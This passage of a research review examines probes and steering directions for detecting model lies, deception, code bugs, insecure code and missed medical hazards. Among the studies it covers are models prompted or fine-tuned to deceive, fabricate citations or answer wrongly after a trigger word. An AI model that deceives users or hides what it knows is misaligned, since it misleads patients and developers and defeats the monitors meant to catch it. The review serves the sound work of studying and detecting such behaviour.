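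An instruction-pair probe may therefore give some information about specialist lies, but much less than its first score suggests. That score is also less reliable because of doubts about the labels. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports labeling errors in the benchmark's harm-pressure data and warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly deny.

### Measuring what the model knows

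Al Zami and colleagues also looked for the model's knowledge directly. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same denials of knowledge as the model's reply. They then subtracted the average hidden state for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. False denials should score higher than honest ones along the resulting knowledge direction.

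They compared it with persona directions, which they built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between the two averages. The table shows AUROCs on lies and honest denials with matching words, though for Gemma only the opening sentence matches.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
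| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly outperformed the random directions on Mistral, did so by a smaller margin on Llama, and only barely did so on Qwen. Gemma's test had only 34 lies, too few to support a conclusion. The direction may also partly reflect the type of question, since a classifier using only the text could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions 95 per cent of the time.

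Persona directions did better on the benchmark overall. On Llama, the best general-use version averaged 0.899 over five datasets, against 0.778 for the instruction-pair probe at the same layer. On lies about knowledge, however, their scores depended mostly on the wording. A direction built from characters who deny what they know flagged 88 per cent of the lies and 95 per cent of the honest denials. A hospital that used it would get an alarm almost every time its assistant admitted not knowing something, which is often the safest response.

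A knowledge direction could in principle distinguish the two wrong doses, since the lying model represents the right dose and the mistaken one doesn't. But the evidence from lies other than denials is discouraging. On a model fine-tuned to invent citations, the knowledge direction scored 0.239, and a detector that combined it with a persona direction scored 0.408. Both tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This is only one specially trained model, but invented citations are a familiar problem in legal work, and the detector would have been misleading there.

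### A probe for each kind of deception

A developer could fit several deception probes if one can't catch every lie. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and forgery, and generated a test set for each kind. The probe for the matching kind of deception ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 test sets, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking. It beat the generic instruction-pair probe on 12.

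On ten existing deception datasets, the generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and the mean rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best specialised probe for each dataset. That last figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick the probes. When they instead picked a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so probes could detect most of these lies, even where the general ones missed them.

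The 16 kinds also overlap. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, which suggests that these probes largely measure the same thing. Seven control probes, including two based on ignorance and hallucination, formed a separate group. This fits the idea that deception and error produce different patterns, although the controls came from instructions and not from the model's own mistakes.

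Medical deceptions at the hospital would fall into several of these categories. Concealing a side effect is a different kind of deception from inventing a trial, and forging a prescription is the same kind as forging a property deed. A probe for "medical deception" might therefore be less useful than one for concealment, but the study didn't test probes by profession.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

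Instruction pairs use explicit orders to deceive, while a medical assistant would more likely mislead a patient because the situation gave it a reason to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception on Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. Some prompts then told it to be honest or deceptive, and others only gave it an incentive to deceive. A language model judged whether the replies to the incentive prompts were honest.

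A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. To reach 0.918, Luikham had to fit the probe at the end of the prompt and apply it to the reply. A user without labelled examples of spontaneous deception might not have found this combination.

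The probe transferred poorly when it also had to classify the type of deception. After training on examples of instructed deception, it correctly classified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. This matters in medicine because a made-up test result and an unmentioned side effect call for different responses.

Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. In situations that only offered an incentive, a judge rated fabrication at 6.2 out of 100 on average. Adding the direction from instructed deception raised this to 84.8, while adding the one from spontaneous deception raised it only to 45.9. Subtracting the instructed direction cut the omission score from 49.7 to 17.4, almost as much as subtracting the spontaneous direction, which cut it to 14.0.

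The two kinds of deception seem to share part of their representation. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance. But Luikham studied only one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios.

### Lies about different subjects

None of these comparisons changes only the subject of the lie. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to change only the subject, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Linear probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on each of the other two.

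The experiment used only 12 facts per subject. Every lie followed the same instruction to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that recognised only the fiction game would also score 1.0, as Nyoma acknowledges. In another test, probes had a mean AUROC of 0.821 when both the model and the way of prompting it to lie changed, so some signal seems to carry over to a new format. But the comparison between subjects kept the same format, so its perfect scores are weak evidence that lies share a direction across subjects.

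*Rift* is more informative about the difference between lies and errors. It measures how much of the variation in a reply's hidden states lies outside their eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ values are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, in decreasing order. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 small to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another copy to give only wrong answers. On the same wrong answers, the first copy's residual rank was 0.165, while the second's was 0.077, almost the same as for honest, correct answers (0.076). Conflict with stored knowledge could explain the difference, since the second copy was not trained on the correct answers. But only the first copy's prompts contained the trigger word, which could have raised the measure by itself. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, hallucinations also scored higher than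 honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), so the measure can respond to uncertainty as well as to lies.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most direct test on medical falsehoods. They prompted models to play a medieval physician and answer 100 questions, such as whether bleeding a patient with a fever makes them weaker. With the character prompt held fixed, their improved truth probe, fitted only on simple non-medical facts, scored 0.998 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.976 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.998 on Gemma 4 31B. For a Victorian character who blames foul air for cholera, the scores were 0.983, 0.873 and 1.000, respectively.

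A direction trained without medical data therefore identified medical falsehoods very well. But the medicine was elementary and the models could answer correctly, so the result doesn't show that the direction would detect a wrong dose when the model has learned that dose as correct.

### Making a model more honest

Steering is another way to test whether dishonesty and error have the same cause. If they did, pushing a model toward honesty should also make it more accurate.

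*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) builds an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model has already made a mistake and someone asks about it. In one, the model missed a security flaw during a code review and can either admit this honestly or deflect. The direction therefore concerns whether the model admits a coding mistake rather than whether it makes one.

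Instead of steering every token, they changed only those on the dishonest side of a boundary m. For a token whose reading ρ along the honesty direction is below m, their mirror method gives a new reading of

ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 0 and α = 4, the strength they used on Llama 3.3 70B, a token at −0.1 moves to 0.7 and one at −1 moves to 7, so tokens close to the boundary change little. Their target method instead moves every token below the boundary to one fixed value on the honest side.

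On MASK, the mirror method raised the model's share of honest answers from 53.6 per cent to 75.5 per cent, and the target method raised it to 81.2 per cent. The direction, which came from the original model, also worked on a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning had lowered the copy's share of honest answers to 46.2 per cent, and steering with the two methods raised it to 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, well above the original model's unsteered score.

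The copy's other bad behaviour improved less. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to 20.8 per cent with the mirror method and to 24.2 per cent with the target method. The original model gave none. Steering made the copy more honest than the original model but did not fully undo the effects of the bad financial training.

Honesty steering also did not improve knowledge. On the MMLU exam, which includes medicine and law, accuracy fell from 82.2 per cent to 78.9 per cent with the mirror method and to 65.8 per cent with the target method. These are overall scores, so some individual answers may have improved, but Herbster and colleagues report no overall gain that would suggest honesty steering corrects ordinary mistakes.

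They traced the larger drop to the boundary. On Llama, the hidden states for ordinary tasks often fell close to the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the target method moved them a long way unnecessarily. A hospital that used the same boundary as an alarm could get warnings about honest, correct answers but none about an honest mistake in a dose.

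## What correctness and security directions measure in code

Programs are easier to label than lies because researchers can run tests to check whether code is correct. Tests miss some faults, but they don't require anyone to interpret the wording of an answer or infer a motive.

Code is a good domain for testing whether a direction tracks errors or something that tends to accompany them, such as task difficulty. Models fail more often on hard tasks, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict failures without detecting bugs. A software team could use it to decide which tasks need extra testing, but not which of ten programs for the same task to keep.

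### The program and the verdict on it

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. Each model then read its own programs and answered Yes or No when asked whether each was correct. Linear probes took as input the hidden state at the last token before that answer.

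The team fitted program probes, which predict whether a program passes its tests, and verdict probes, which predict whether the model's Yes or No about the program is right. The two targets can differ, as when a model correctly rejects a faulty program. A good verdict probe would be useful because the models' verdicts on their own programs were right only 57 to 74 per cent of the time, averaged over passing and failing programs.

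The team then changed either the benchmark or the programming language. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that call software libraries. For the language test, they used LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and never put the same problem in both training and test data. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder. The last column uses only the model's probability for its answer, which requires no training examples.

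| Target | Test data | Probe fitted on the same kind of data | Transferred probe | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Verdict | LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
| Verdict | Another language | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| Program | BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Program | LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| Program | Another language | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |

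The verdict probe fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.699 on that benchmark but 0.480 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. Some of that 0.22 drop comes from BigCodeBench being harder, since a probe fitted on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.639. Comparing the two probes on BigCodeBench gives a fairer measure of the transfer loss, 0.16.

The kinds of mistakes also differ between the benchmarks. In one data split, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72 per cent of its BigCodeBench programs, but only 40 per cent passed. Together with the accuracy of its verdicts, these figures imply that a No was right about 74 per cent of the time and a Yes only 46 per cent. Trusting every No and doubting every Yes would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.61, close to the fitted probe's 0.639. On LiveCodeBench, the two answers were about equally reliable, so the same rule would give 0.48. The verdict probe fitted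 on BigCodeBench scored 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, so it may have learned little more than which answer to distrust.

Program probes transferred better, but they often scored no higher than the model's own confidence. On LiveCodeBench, confidence scored 0.815 and the transferred probe scored 0.697. When the programming language changed, the probe scored 0.035 higher than confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. On gpt-oss, the same kind of change lowered the program probe's score from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as confidence at 0.691. A team moving to a new programming language could therefore start with the model's confidence and skip labelling data for a probe.

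*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes PtTrust, an earlier detector of faulty lines that found errors in Java after training only on Python. The tests mainly involved repairing, translating and editing code, which are easier than writing whole programs.

### A subspace that controls the verdict

Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that determines the model's verdict. They took the hidden states for two programs, a base b and a source s, and copied part of the source's state into the base's:

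h′ = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

The columns of R are six perpendicular directions of length one. If R instead had a single column that picked out the first coordinate, then h(b) = (1, 5) and h(s) = (−2, 3) would give h′ = (−2, 5). The model then finishes its answer from the altered state h′. Training adjusts R until the model gives the source's verdict on the base program.

The result is a causally localised subspace, meaning one that researchers found by changing it and watching the output change. The team fitted a logistic regression on the six numbers Rᵀh to predict the verdict, using only programs the model had judged correctly. They then scored each new verdict by how far the predicted probability was from one half, on the assumption that a clear Yes or No is more likely to be right than a borderline answer.

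On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, this small probe scored 0.728 and the ordinary probe scored 0.668. The small probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 ± 0.021. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61, so having few dimensions doesn't explain the gain.

It helped in only one direction between benchmarks. When fitted on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.695, compared with 0.516 for the ordinary probe and 0.669 for confidence. Its scoring rule may have helped here, because it treats Yes and No alike and so can't learn to discount one of them. When fitted on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, it scored 0.485. It was also no better than the best ordinary method at predicting whether programs in a new language were correct, and on gpt-oss it was not significantly better on verdicts either.

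The gpt-oss results also show that a subspace can control a verdict without predicting whether the verdict is right. In some later layers, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 per cent of the time. But in new languages, probes on those subspaces predicted whether verdicts were right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than probes on random subspaces.

### Hard problems and faulty programs

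All the AUROCs so far are pooled, meaning they compare programs written for different problems as well as programs for the same one. A pooled AUROC can be high even if the probe is poor at choosing between programs for the same problem.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which eight pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which two pass. A probe scores every program for the easy problem above every program for the hard one. Within each problem, it ranks a passing program above a failing one 60 per cent of the time. Pairing each of the ten passing programs with each of the ten failing ones gives 100 pairs:

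- In 64 pairs, the passing program is for the easy problem and the failing one is for the hard problem. The probe gets all of these right.
- In 32 pairs, both programs are for the same problem. The probe gets about 19 of these right.
- In 4 pairs, the passing program is for the hard problem and the failing one is for the easy problem. The probe gets all of these wrong.

The pooled AUROC is about 0.83, while the within-problem AUROC is 0.60.

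Campos and colleagues found much the same pattern in real probes. They compared program probes that read the hidden states at three different points, one of them before the model had written any code. These are the results without a change of language:

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the verdict | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
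| End of the finished code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the probe given only the problem did as well on the pooled measure as the probes given the program. The probes given the program must therefore have detected mostly how hard each problem was for that model.

On gpt-oss, seeing the program raised within-problem scores to 0.77–0.78, but they fell to 0.61–0.62 when the language changed. In the team's main comparison of methods across languages, within-problem scores for program correctness were only 0.58–0.64 on both models, while pooled scores were 0.67–0.81. The causal subspace's advantage on verdicts also came mainly from identifying problems that the model judged badly.

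Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, studied the signal that exists before a model writes any code. He took the hidden state at the end of 444 LiveCodeBench prompts and fitted a probe to predict whether the first attempt by Qwen3-4B would pass. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so he removed its linear effect from each coordinate j of the hidden state:

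h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × length)

He estimated aⱼ and bⱼ from the training data. The probe still scored 0.842, so it used much more than length. However, the experiment had only one attempt per task, so it could only compare different tasks, and the 0.842 may still measure task difficulty.

Length is also only a rough measure of difficulty. On maths problems, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.84 for similar probes, about 0.70 for length, and 0.77 for a classifier that used only the problem's word frequencies. A code probe should therefore also outperform word frequencies and LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard ratings.

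Coding agents edit existing software over many steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 agent runs with two models and fitted probes to predict whether the current code passed its tests. The best AUROC was 0.83. Probes for full or partial correctness lost only 0.04 to 0.09 AUROC when moved between two benchmarks of real software tasks. Probes for whether code was well formed fell to near chance, probably because nearly all the code in one benchmark was well formed.

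Silva's team also found that probes could predict test results up to about 25 steps ahead. They take this as evidence that the hidden states represent future edits, but part of the result has simpler explanations. The median run contained 52 steps but only two edits, so the code may often be unchanged 25 steps later. At 50 steps ahead, the AUROC levelled off at about 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other. Task difficulty would produce such a plateau, because difficulty doesn't change as the agent works.

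### Isolating the bug

Ribeiro and colleagues controlled for task difficulty by using each direction to choose one of four programs for the same task. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They built on *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), which had tried one way of fitting the direction and reached 41 to 63 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. The new study tried 576 combinations of fitting method, prompt wording, token position, training data, benchmark and model.

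No combination was best everywhere. The only consistent pattern was in the fitting method, where the difference of means generally beat principal components. The better token position depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, one version of the difference-of-means direction reached 71 to 77 per cent with hidden states averaged over the whole program, and 48 to 54 per cent at the last token. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it reached 50 to 64 per cent with averaging and 65 to 75 per cent at the last token.

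Fitting directions on data from outside the benchmark reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Averaged over the settings, directions fitted on HumanEval chose correctly on that benchmark 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for directions fitted on another set of Python exercises. On BigCodeBench, the corresponding figures were 52 and 35 per cent. Directions fitted on tasks written by a language model chose correctly on BigCodeBench 22 per cent of the time, which is below chance.

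The team then tried to make the training data cleaner. A correct program and a failed attempt usually differ in many ways, such as variable names and overall structure. So they introduced single faults into correct programs, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and kept only the versions that failed their tests. A direction fitted on such pairs should reflect little except the bug.

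On BigCodeBench, these directions separated unseen pairs of the same kind with 83.3 per cent accuracy. But when used to choose among the benchmark's real candidate programs, they were accurate only 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for directions fitted on real failed attempts. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised accuracy from 19.6 to 32.9 per cent, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the failure. Adding versions of the faulty programs that kept the fault but changed the variable names barely affected the results. On HumanEval the drop in accuracy was much smaller, from 52.8 to 47.6 per cent.

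Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independent attempts. A deleted line may leave the rest of a program looking odd, but a model's own mistake often reads naturally.

The directions fitted on real attempts may partly measure programming style. Each training pair combined the benchmark's reference solution with a model's failed attempt, so the programs differed in author as well as correctness. A direction that captured the reference style would do well on any test where the right option is also a reference solution. The single-fault pairs remove this cue because both programs come from the same reference solution.

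### Directions for secure code

A program can pass every functional test and still be open to attack, for example if it inserts user text directly into a database command. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for a direction that separates secure from insecure code. They showed models two versions of a program, labelled A and B, and recorded the hidden state after each answer letter. Their security direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for secure and insecure choices.

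They fitted separate directions for Python, C++ and Java in five models. The cosine similarity between languages ranged from 0.58 to 0.95, far above what unrelated directions would give. All three sets of examples used the same two-option format, which may account for some of the similarity. Security directions were much less similar to functional correctness directions, with cosines between 0.02 and 0.44.

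The team then added the Python direction to the hidden states of six models as the models completed 91 programs in Python and C or C++, covering 34 types of weakness. The share of programs that both worked and passed the security checks rose in every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. On a second benchmark, which also included Go and JavaScript, this share rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points in the four models tested.

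One direction can therefore help slightly across several languages and many weaknesses, though some of the gain may be noise. In Llama 3.1, adding the direction raised the share of secure, working programs from 49.7 to 52.9 per cent, but subtracting it also raised the share, to 50.6 per cent.

The share of programs that passed their functional tests never fell by much. On the first benchmark, it rose in four models, barely changed in one and fell by 2.4 percentage points in CodeLlama. On the second, it fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points in three of the four models.

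In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) fitted a separate direction for each of five weaknesses in Python code and applied each direction to selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose the heads by switching off one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for secure code changed. They also tried ranking heads by how well their outputs separated secure from insecure code, but this ranking had almost no correlation with the heads' effects on what the model wrote.

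The stronger steering often broke programs, so Yan and Yao added a second direction, fitted on secure programs that worked and ones that didn't. The table shows the percentage of programs with the weakness, followed by the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged to work.

| Weakness | No steering | Security direction | Security and correctness directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to forbidden files | 32.9 / 72.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
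| Malicious scripts in web pages | 54.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Running injected code | 51.0 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 64.7 / 58.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Steering with the security direction alone reduced the share of working programs by 18.6 points for forbidden files and 15.7 points for injected code. Adding the correctness direction recovered some of the first loss and all of the second. It worked best on unsafe loading of stored data, where the secure version usually replaces one dangerous function with a safe one. Secure handling of file paths varies more, and steering with both directions there gave a worse balance of security and correctness than no steering.

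These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each weakness had only 51 to 70 test questions and the team chose the steering settings on those same questions. When they chose the settings on separate examples, steering still improved the balance for four of the five weaknesses. The double method also improved results for all five weaknesses in Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, using directions fitted on that model's own code.

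The two studies used different benchmarks and steering methods, so their results don't show whether a separate direction for each weakness works better than a single direction for all of them. A direct test would apply the direction for one weakness to the other four. Both methods change hidden states only while the model runs, unlike fine-tuning on insecure code, which can also alter the model's behaviour outside programming.

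### From plain statements to programs

Nearly all the directions above were fitted on code. They show that coding failures can be detected from a model's activations, but not that a truth direction fitted on statements about cities would detect a bug. No published study seems to have tested such a direction on programs that pass or fail their tests. Vaddi and Vaddi's work with trivia classifiers is similar, but code was the outlier among their six domains.

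Wendlinger and colleagues compared their Python security direction with a direction for hallucination in ordinary text. The cosines were between −0.13 and −0.31 in three models, so hidden states for insecure code are shifted slightly towards hallucination. We can infer little about bugs from this, because in two of the models, the general-purpose ones, the security direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for functional correctness.

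There is some evidence that self-assessment carries over to code. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on maths or science to judge whether they can solve a problem. Without further training, they also became better at judging this for 722 Python problems. Their F₁ score, averaged over the possible answers, rose from 0.36 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.41 to 0.63 in another. But the training changed the models, so the result doesn't show that a fixed direction would transfer. Predicting whether they can solve a problem is also, again, closer to recognising difficulty than to finding a bug.

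If a truth direction did transfer to code, it might carry the model's opinion of a program instead of the program's correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates the two by sorting answers into four groups: correct answers that the model endorses (A) or rejects (B), and wrong answers that it endorses (C) or rejects (D). A comparison of A with D mixes both properties:

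μA − μD = ½[(μA + μB) − (μC + μD)] + ½[(μA + μC) − (μB + μD)]

The first bracket is the difference between correct and wrong answers, and the second is the difference between endorsed and rejected ones. In four models, the endorsement direction kept the expected sign in every transfer test across maths, factual recall and two general benchmarks, but the correctness direction did not.

The study didn't include code, but a direction that tracked endorsement would be a poor bug detector for a model that approves its own mistakes. Campos and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen3-Coder accepted about 65 per cent of its faulty programs on BigCodeBench.

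## Whether a readable medical error can be corrected by steering

If a probe can detect that a medical assistant is about to miss an emergency, steering the assistant's hidden states towards the right answer might prevent the error. Two 2026 studies tested this kind of steering, one on triage cases and one on exam questions. Both used directions fitted on medical examples, which is the most favourable case, because a direction fitted on trivia would also have to transfer to medicine to correct errors there.

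No published medical study seems to have tested that harder case by steering with a general truth or honesty direction. The closest results are discouraging. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction slightly favoured wrong answers even on simple facts, and Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering lowered scores on an exam that includes medicine. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA itself and reported gains of 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, none statistically significant.

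### Missed emergencies in triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 400 short patient cases, asking whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, for reasons such as a child's overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The team searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained such a phrase. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

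The model's hidden states looked far more informative than its yes/no output. Basu and colleagues averaged these states over the prompt's tokens and fitted a logistic regression probe for hazards at each layer. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. The AUROC of a yes/no output is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here is (0.451 + 0.844)/2 = 0.65, so the gap is 0.33. The paper describes a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but it gets that figure by subtracting the output's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC, which are different measures.

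The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from a US public insurance programme. A probe that recognised only the source of the text would have an AUROC of

(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) / 2 = 0.83

Basu and colleagues report the models' replies separately for each source, but give the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases combined. The pooled figure still limits how much this shortcut can explain. The probe misranked about 680 of the 36,864 possible pairs of one hazard and one benign case. Even if all 680 were pairs in which a physician wrote both texts, the AUROC for those 8,976 pairs would be 0.92. For the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, it could be as low as 0.70.

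Mixing the sources also inflates the AUROC of the model's replies, which is only 0.57 within the physician-written cases and 0.58 within the real messages. So at least for the physician-written cases, there is a large gap between what a probe can read and what the model writes.

It is less clear that the model "knows" about the hazard. A probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up each word. Cases about overdoses and allergic reactions probably use words that benign cases don't, and a probe could detect those words whether or not the model represents the hazard. A classifier based on word counts would have shown how much the hidden states add, but Basu and colleagues don't report one.

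The number of missed hazards is also uncertain. The model often advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", a phrase the keyword search didn't cover. When the team refined the search, sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 per cent and misses fell from 79 to 39.

### Four attempts at correction

Basu and colleagues tried four interventions. Their other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down. They changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many separate features, and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their typical level in detected cases.

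The other two interventions are nearly the same. Each takes the difference of means between the hazards that Qwen detected and the ones it missed, scales it to length one, and adds a multiple of it to the last token's hidden state. The team calls this "activation patching" when it is done at layer 22, and steering with a "truthfulness separator vector" when it is done at layer 23. Despite its name, the vector comes only from triage cases, not from true and false statements.

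| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
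| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The autoencoder edit changed no outputs, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But the result would be the same if the edit never took effect, and the study has no test showing that the edit could change any output.

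The strongest steering at layer 23 raised sensitivity from 45 to 56 per cent. A random direction did poorly at strength 5, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from disturbing the model, but the team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

Even this gain may be overstated. The team fitted the direction on the same 144 hazards it tried to correct, and they don't report what steering did to the 256 benign cases. The direction points towards replies that raise an alarm, so steering may also have increased false alarms. That would matter because only 6 per cent of the real messages contained a hazard. The keyword search decided which hazards counted as detected, so part of the gain may come from changes in how the model phrases its advice. Refining the search raised measured sensitivity by 28 points without changing the model, compared with about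 10 points for the best steering.

### Slips on a medical exam

Liu studied errors that a model should be able to avoid. He had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 10,178 training questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, ten times each. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were correct, he labelled the long wrong ones "overthinking". Over 99 per cent of wrong answers were long enough to qualify, so in practice the label depends on how often the model gets the question right. These errors, which are slips in the sense used here, made up 31 per cent of the model's wrong answers.

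A probe could distinguish slips from other wrong answers, but not well. It recognised 90 per cent of the other errors but only 34 per cent of the slips, so its balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, was 62.3 per cent. Its raw accuracy was 71.6 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing "not a slip". The paper's abstract reports the 71.6 per cent as balanced accuracy, but the body reports it as raw accuracy. Separating slips from correct answers was easier, with an accuracy of 81.5 per cent at the best layer.

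Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 test questions. He used differences of means, probe weights, directions taken from the end of the question, and subspaces of up to five directions, and he also steered several layers at once. The largest gain in accuracy, 1.8 points, was not statistically significant. Nine further configurations on Qwen 2.5 7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

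Steering changed many answers, but it made about as many wrong as it corrected. In one typical run, it corrected about 142 of the model's 444 wrong answers and turned about 144 of the 829 correct ones wrong.

These results rule out a large repair more firmly than a small one. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers, which corrects every slip by definition, raised test accuracy by 7.4 points. A direction that corrected a quarter of the slips and caused no new errors would gain only about 2 points, too little for a single run to detect reliably. The 29 runs are not independent tests, because they share the same questions and use closely related directions. This weakens Liu's argument that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if the true effect were 2.5 points or more.

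Some interventions were clearly harmful. Liu computed three directions, each pointing from one kind of error (slips, missing facts or faulty logic) towards correct answers. Steering with the component that all three share should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 12.1 points.

Erasing the slip direction at layer 16 also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, the loss was 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average and −2.0 at worst. The abstract attributes this result to LEACE, but Liu used plain projection. A version that corrected for noise lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant.

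The slip signal partly carried over to other subjects. Liu applied a probe fitted on MedQA to science, mathematics and engineering questions from the MMLU exam. The probe separated slips from correct answers with a balanced accuracy of 61.4 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for a probe fitted on the MMLU questions themselves, so it kept a little over half the advantage over guessing. Steering didn't improve accuracy on these subjects either. The targeted direction left accuracy unchanged on 300 questions, and the shared direction lowered it by 7.0 points.

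### Why steering towards "correct" can do harm

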